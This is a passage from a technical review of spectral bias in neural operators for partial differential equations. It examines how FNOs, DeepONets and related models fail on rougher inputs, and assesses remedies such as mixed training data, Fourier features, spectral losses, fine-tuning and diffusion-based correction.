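If an input comes from a Gaussian training distribution, each $z_k$ has a standard deviation of 1. If the model was trained on inputs with a $k^{-4}$ spectrum and the test input has a $k^{-2}$ spectrum, the standard deviation of $z_k$ is $k$, so mode 10 is typically ten times as large as in training. With 100 modes, a warning whenever any $|z_k|$ exceeds 3 would flag 24% of inputs from the training distribution. Raising the limit to 4 cuts this to 0.6%, and rough inputs would still exceed it easily.

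This check requires only one Fourier transform, but it doesn't account for the equation or the model. It would flag almost every white input in the 100-mode Poisson example, although the trained model's error on them was only 3%. It can also miss inputs that combine familiar modes in unfamiliar ways. A sharp pulse and a noisy function can have the same energy in every mode, and the FNOs in *KANO* lost accuracy on localised functions even though no mode was missing. Dong and Cheng's effective error includes the model's gain errors, but calculating it requires the correct gains.

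### Measuring the equation's residual

The residual is what remains when we insert a prediction into the equation. For the Poisson equation $-u''=f$ and a prediction $\hat u$, it is $r=f+\hat u''$. If $\hat u$ has the correct boundary values and its error is $e=\hat u-u$, then $r=e''$, and in mode $k$

$$r_k=-\pi^2k^2e_k .$$

The error is therefore at most $\lVert r\rVert/\pi^2$, so a small residual guarantees an accurate solution. A large residual is harder to interpret, because an error in mode 50 produces a residual 2,500 times as large as an equal error in mode 1. In a dense network with a flat error floor, most of the residual comes from the highest modes, even if they hardly affect the solution.

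Checking a prediction against the equation alone does not always reveal a mistake. For example, a prediction of zero everywhere satisfies a transport equation exactly, and the error shows up only when the prediction is compared with the starting state. The usual physics-informed loss, described by Xu and colleagues (2025), therefore adds a separate penalty for errors at the boundary. This loss averages the squared residual over random points, and a few points can miss a narrow feature. If a sharp front occupies a thousandth of the domain, 1,000 random points miss it completely 37% of the time. Khodakarami and colleagues (2026) warn that a network can satisfy the equation on average and still get the fine detail wrong.

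Some models don't output enough to check the residual. Xie and Luo's wave models predict the displacement at only one fixed time, so a user can't compute the time derivatives in the residual.

### Testing the response to each mode

Gao, Yang and Karniadakis (2026), in *Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks*, examine how a prediction changes when one wave is added to the input. Their models receive five solved examples of an unknown equation, followed by a new input. The audit holds the examples fixed and computes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input values. For a sine or cosine wave $\phi_k$ with $k$ cycles, the model's local gain is

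$$\hat g(k)=\frac{\lVert J\phi_k\rVert}{\lVert\phi_k\rVert}.$$

Automatic differentiation gives $J$ without any new solutions, but checking whether $J$ is right requires something to compare it with. For Burgers' equation, Gao and colleagues use derivatives from a conventional solver, which provides the true solutions anyway. For simpler equations, a known property can replace the solver. For example, transport at constant speed must leave every wave's amplitude unchanged and must not turn one wavenumber into another.

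A model can preserve the amplitude of every wave but move the waves by the wrong distance, an error that the gain doesn't measure. If the displacement is off by 0.005 of the domain, the relative error is 13% for a wave with 4 cycles and 50% for one with 16, even though the gain is exactly 1 for both. Gao and colleagues therefore also compare the phase of each wave and the full matrix of responses between modes.

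In one experiment on rougher inputs, they trained one transport model on functions with up to 8 modes and another on functions with up to 16, then tested both on each kind. On the 16-mode functions, the 8-mode model had the larger error and gave waves above mode 8 the wrong phase. They show the errors only in graphs. For scale, their sampling rule implies that a model that handled modes 1 to 8 perfectly and returned nothing above them would have an error of 19% on the 16-mode functions.

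In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gain above the highest training mode to spectral bias. Missing data is a simpler explanation, since no training function contained those modes. The audit shows which responses are wrong, but not which of these causes is responsible. It is also local, so for a nonlinear equation, a correct response to a tiny added wave does not guarantee a correct response to a large one.

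### Adding the missing modes

The same experiment suggests that a small change to the training data can remedy missing modes. Adding modes 9 to 16 under the sampling rule raised the variance of the training functions by only 3.7%, and the resulting model kept the correct phases over a wider range of modes.

If the roughness of future inputs is unknown, training can mix several length scales. The DeepONets for bubble growth, described earlier, had lower and more even errors after training on a wide range of scales. We can calculate the effect for the 100-mode Poisson example by drawing half the training inputs from the smooth rule and half from the white rule with the same total variance. The loss of this linear model depends only on the average variance in each mode, which is now

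$$s_k=\tfrac12k^{-4}+\tfrac12(0.010823).$$

At training time 100, the mixture has an error of 0.47% on smooth tests and 5.5% on white ones. Smooth training alone gives 0.47% and 7.3%, so the mixture has almost no effect on smooth-test error at this point. At time 1,000, the mixture's errors are 0.0005% and 0.018%, compared with 0.062% and 3.1% for smooth training. White training alone reaches 0.002% on white tests by then, but its error at time 100 is still 34%. The mixture is a safe choice when the length of training is uncertain, although an optimised training distribution can do better if the test rule is known. In practice, rough inputs may also need a finer grid, which increases the computation needed for each training solution.

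Active selection chooses training inputs one batch at a time. The learner estimates its uncertainty on a pool of unsolved inputs, runs the conventional solver on the most uncertain ones and adds the results to the training set. It can estimate uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting weights and measuring how much their predictions differ. This should work well for a mode that is absent from training, because each network's response to it depends on that network's starting weights. This approach requires several training runs, plus a solver run for every selected input.

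The pool limits what selection can achieve. If it contains 1,000 inputs from the smooth rule, the largest mode 10 coefficient among them is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, which gives that mode roughly 12 times its average energy. Inputs with a $k^{-2}$ spectrum have, on average, 100 times as much energy in mode 10 as inputs from the smooth rule, so rough inputs still have to be added to the pool.

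### Why faster learning of output modes is not enough

Several remedies give high-frequency errors in the output more weight. The linear model shows what this can and can't do. Let $\Delta_{jk}$ be the error in output mode $j$ caused by input mode $k$, and multiply the squared error in output mode $j$ by a weight $w_j$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\Delta_{jk}}{dt}=-w_j\,\sigma_k^2\,\Delta_{jk}.$$

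A larger $w_j$ speeds up learning in proportion, but if the input mode has no energy ($\sigma_k=0$), the rate is zero whatever the weight. The following methods can therefore sharpen outputs on familiar inputs without making the model more reliable on unfamiliar ones.

### Fourier features and multi-scale networks

Fourier features replace a coordinate $x$ with a set of waves, $a_b\cos(2\pi bx)$ and $a_b\sin(2\pi bx)$, for chosen frequencies $b$. If only the weights on these waves are trainable, the kernel is

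$$K(x,x')=\sum_b a_b^2\cos\big(2\pi b(x-x')\big).$$

The eigenvalue for frequency $b$ is proportional to $a_b^2$, so equal amplitudes give equal learning rates. A frequency outside the encoding's set has an eigenvalue of zero. In a full network, later layers can produce other frequencies, but the choice of frequencies in the encoding still matters. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* notes that such encodings flatten the kernel's spectrum when the relevant range of wavenumbers is known in advance. Widening the network does not change how fast the eigenvalues decay.

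A network with good features can still train poorly. Khodakarami and colleagues used such features in networks that each learn a single solution, $\sin(3\pi x)\cos(3\pi y)$, of a reaction–diffusion equation. The features covered the frequencies in this solution, but a tanh network with about 14,600 parameters still had a 14% error when trained with Adam. Training with the second-order optimiser SS-Broyden took a third of the time and gave an error of about 0.0001%. The experiment doesn't measure the separate effect of the features, because every network had them. It also doesn't test distribution shift, because it has no new input functions.

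In a DeepONet, Fourier features in the trunk help to represent oscillating solutions but don't help the branch, which processes the input function. *Multi-scale DeepOnet (Mscale-DeepOnet) for Mitigating Spectral Bias in Learning High Frequency Operators* (Wang, Liu and Cai, 2025) uses multi-scale networks for both parts, with subnetworks that receive the same input multiplied by different factors. Stretching the coordinate by 20 turns a function with 20 cycles between 0 and 1 into one with a single cycle per unit, which a subnetwork can fit as a slow wave. A related earlier model, *MscaleFNO* (2024), did substantially better on high-frequency wave scattering than an ordinary FNO with a similar number of parameters. Better accuracy on oscillating functions like those in the training data does not show that a model will handle rougher ones.

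A paper can test distribution shift without testing roughness. *UFO* (Qiao, Karniadakis and Muniruzzaman, 2026) combines a Fourier-based encoding of the input with a network that takes the output location as an input. It trained on 128 step-shaped starting states of a heat equation and tested six step positions within the training range. UFO's errors were between 6% and 13%, compared with 6% to 21% for DeepONet and 16% to 30% for FNO. This test doesn't vary roughness, because moving a step doesn't change how fast its spectrum falls with frequency. The paper's test far outside the training range adds a constant to the forcing and the solution of a Helmholtz problem, which doesn't change roughness either.

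### Weighting the loss

The simplest way to emphasise high modes is to penalise errors in the solution's slope, which multiplies each mode's learning rate by $k^2$. Rates that fell as $k^{-2}$ become equal, and rates that fell as $k^{-4}$ now fall as $k^{-2}$. Xu and colleagues warn that higher derivatives can make training unstable.

The spectral loss that Khodakarami and colleagues tested groups the wavenumbers into bins, takes the logarithm of the energy in each bin and penalises the difference between prediction and truth. The logarithm makes a 10% energy error count equally in a high-energy bin and a low-energy one. But energy contains no information about position, so the loss does not penalise a prediction that matches the truth except for being shifted to one side.

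On the supersonic jet, the added loss cut the convolutional neural operator's spectrum error from 0.117 to 0.021 but raised its image error from 0.051 to 0.054, the same trade-off as with the FNO. DeepONet's spectrum error rose slightly. In the earthquake task, the loss reduced the FNO's spectrum error from 0.149 to 0.082 but doubled DeepOKAN's error in the roof movement, from 0.0022 to 0.0044. The loss changes only training, so predictions take no longer.

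The jet experiment trained on the first 800 frames of one recording and tested on the last 100. The earthquake experiment tested on 44 unseen records. Neither controlled the roughness of the test inputs, so the results show better spectra on similar data but do not establish robustness to rougher inputs.

### Training on the remaining error

Multi-stage training adds a second model that learns to predict the first model's error. *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* describes one such method, SpecBoost, in which a second FNO learns the high-frequency part of the difference between the true solution and the first FNO's prediction.

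In the linear Poisson model under gradient flow, adding a second stage does no better than training the first for longer. If the first model leaves an error $\Delta$ and a second linear model starts at zero, their combined error decays as $\Delta e^{-\Sigma t}$, just as it would if the first had continued training. Any benefit from a second stage must therefore come from something this linear analysis leaves out, such as extra capacity, a different loss or an optimiser that responds to the size of the error. Retaining more modes in the second network may not help on its own, since in the earlier experiment with 8, 16 and 32 retained modes, the larger networks did no better on unfamiliar inputs.

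The paper's refinement method applies the same correction module repeatedly, and training penalizes high-frequency errors more at each successive step. Under certain assumptions, the corrections converge to a single fixed point. If each step halves the distance to that point, about 3% of the original distance remains after five steps. But the fixed point may not be the true solution, so the module may reliably converge to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input. The paper reports accuracy improvements of up to 56% on a turbulent flow benchmark, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of making inputs rougher. Each refinement step also requires another pass through the module, so predictions take more compute.

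### Scaling hidden features

Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spectral Bias in Neural Operators via High-Frequency Scaling for Physical Systems*, change the features inside a convolutional network. They cut each feature map into square patches $X_i$ and average all the patches into one mean patch $D$. The scaled patch is

$$\hat X_i=X_i+\lambda_D D+\lambda_H(X_i-D),$$

with trainable factors $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_H$ for each channel.

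They call $X_i-D$ the high-frequency component, but it also contains slow waves. If a one-dimensional map of 64 points is split into patches of 8, averaging the eight patches cancels every wave whose wavenumber is not a multiple of 8, so a wave with one cycle across the map lies entirely in $X_i-D$. It is more accurate to say that the method amplifies differences between patches. This helps explain why it worked better on boiling flows, where bubbles create sharp local features, than on turbulence that looks similar everywhere.

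Across boiling models with 2 to 16 million parameters, scaling reduced the root-mean-square temperature error by an average of 12.4%, and by 18.2% in and around the bubbles. For a turbulent flow, the relative error fell from 5.3% to 4.7%. Scaling increased the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the time per training step by 10% to 30%. The boiling tests used heater temperatures that were absent from training, but the experiment did not vary roughness separately. On the turbulent flow, scaling gave little or no benefit when the original predictions were extremely smooth, which suggests it may help little under severe shifts.

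### Fine-tuning on the equation

Some remedies are applied only once the test input is known. *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, by Zhu and colleagues, is an early example that tested inputs with shorter length scales than those in training. It measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, then corrected the DeepONet's predictions using either the governing equation or a few new measurements. The corrections either fine-tuned the trained network or combined its prediction with the new information in a second model.

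Fine-tuning on the equation starts from the trained weights and minimises the equation's residual for one new input, so it needs no true solution. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) used the same idea with an FNO and reported good transfer between flows with different Reynolds numbers, which measure inertia relative to viscosity. Changing the Reynolds number changes the equation, though it can also make the solutions rougher.

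The 100-mode Poisson example shows both the appeal of this method and its limits. Suppose that gradient descent adjusts the coefficients of the predicted solution directly, with a step size that removes the error in mode 100 at once. Each step then multiplies the error in mode $k$ by

$$1-\left(\frac{k}{100}\right)^4.$$

The high modes converge first, so mode 50 reaches 1% of its initial error in 72 steps, while mode 10 needs about 46,000. Although the smooth-trained model already has the lowest modes right, most of its error on white tests lies in modes 5 to 9, which converge even more slowly than mode 10. Even 46,000 steps would reduce its total error only from 3.1% to 1.0%.

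Adjusting the network's weights changes these rates, because each rate also includes a kernel eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-4}$, the two effects cancel and all modes converge at similar rates. Real networks won't match this exactly, and the 2021 paper lists slow convergence of gradient-based fine-tuning as a limitation. The method must also take less computation than running a conventional solver on the same input, since the solver needs no training.

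A later variant, *DeepONet as a Multi-Operator Extrapolation Model* (2024), trains on data from several operators, then fine-tunes on the equation of a new one. This is mainly meant for transfer to a different operator, which is a separate problem from handling rougher inputs to the same operator.

### Fine-tuning on sparse measurements

If the equation is unknown but some sensors record the true solution, fine-tuning can instead fit the prediction to their readings. A few readings rarely determine the whole solution. For example, with 20 sensors and a DeepONet that has 100 trunk functions, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the readings exactly. Starting from the trained weights favours solutions close to the original prediction, which helps only if that prediction was roughly right. Fine-tuning only the branch leaves the trunk functions unchanged, so it can't add detail they can't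 represent. The method also needs sensors and a new fit for every test input.

### Correction with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can supply detail that neither the sensors nor the neural operator provides. It learns what realistic solutions look like by removing noise from training examples, and generates a new solution by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (Perrone, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to correct a frozen FNO-based model of earthquake waves. Each step also pulls the sample towards the sensor readings and the neural operator's prediction.

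The second pull depends on frequency. From 2,000 pairs of predictions and true solutions, Perrone and colleagues estimate the relation

$$\hat u_k=H_ku_k+\eta_k ,$$

where $H_k$ is the share of the true coefficient $u_k$ that the operator reproduces on average, and $\eta_k$ is a random error with variance $s_k^2$. If the true coefficient has variance $P_k$, the reliability of mode $k$ depends on

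$$\gamma_k=\frac{s_k^2}{H_k^2P_k}.$$

The best linear estimate of $u_k$ from the prediction leaves a fraction $\gamma_k/(1+\gamma_k)$ of the variance of $u_k$ unexplained, which is about 1% when $\gamma_k=0.01$ and 80% when $\gamma_k=4$. The method therefore relies heavily on the operator's prediction at low frequencies, where $\gamma_k$ is small, and gives it little weight at high frequencies, where $\gamma_k$ is large.

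Perrone and colleagues ran their tests on 1,000 unseen simulations, with sensors at 51 or 20 of the 1,024 surface points. In the last column, zero means the energy between 2 and 5 Hz is correct on average, and negative values mean it is too low.

| Method | Sensors | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | High-frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural operator alone | 0 | 0.133 | 0.224 | −0.239 |
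| Diffusion and sensors | 51 | 0.113 | 0.217 | −0.232 |
| Adding the operator, same weight at all frequencies | 51 | 0.099 | 0.180 | −0.210 |
| Adding the operator, weight by frequency | 51 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.002 |
| Diffusion and sensors | 20 | 0.168 | 0.280 | −0.557 |
| Adding the operator, same weight at all frequencies | 20 | 0.119 | 0.203 | −0.253 |
| Adding the operator, weight by frequency | 20 | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.047 |

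Weighting by frequency almost removes the average bias, but with 20 sensors it increases the root-mean-square error. As with the wave equation, misplaced detail can add more to the squared error than missing detail. The corrected waves may still be more useful to an engineer who needs realistic shaking strengths. Despite the small average, the high-frequency bias varies between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for 51 sensors and 0.19 for 20.

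Each corrected prediction takes 64 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the diffusion model, while the neural operator makes its prediction in a single pass. Training the diffusion model took 27,000 simulations. The sensor readings in these tests were also simulated, so the tests don't show how well the method works with real instruments.

All the tests used geologies and earthquake sources from the training distribution. On rougher inputs, the operator could become unreliable at frequencies where the calibration still gives it a large weight. Perrone and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest flagging samples whose error statistics differ from the calibrated values. The sensors would limit the errors only near their locations.

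A diffusion model can also start from the neural operator's prediction without sensor data. In the 2025 boiling experiments, this reduced the error in the energy spectrum by 27.8% on average but generally left the temperature error unchanged. Training the diffusion model took two to four times as much computation as training the operator. The diffusion model could barely correct large errors in the operator's prediction, such as misplaced bubble edges, and rougher inputs can cause errors that large.
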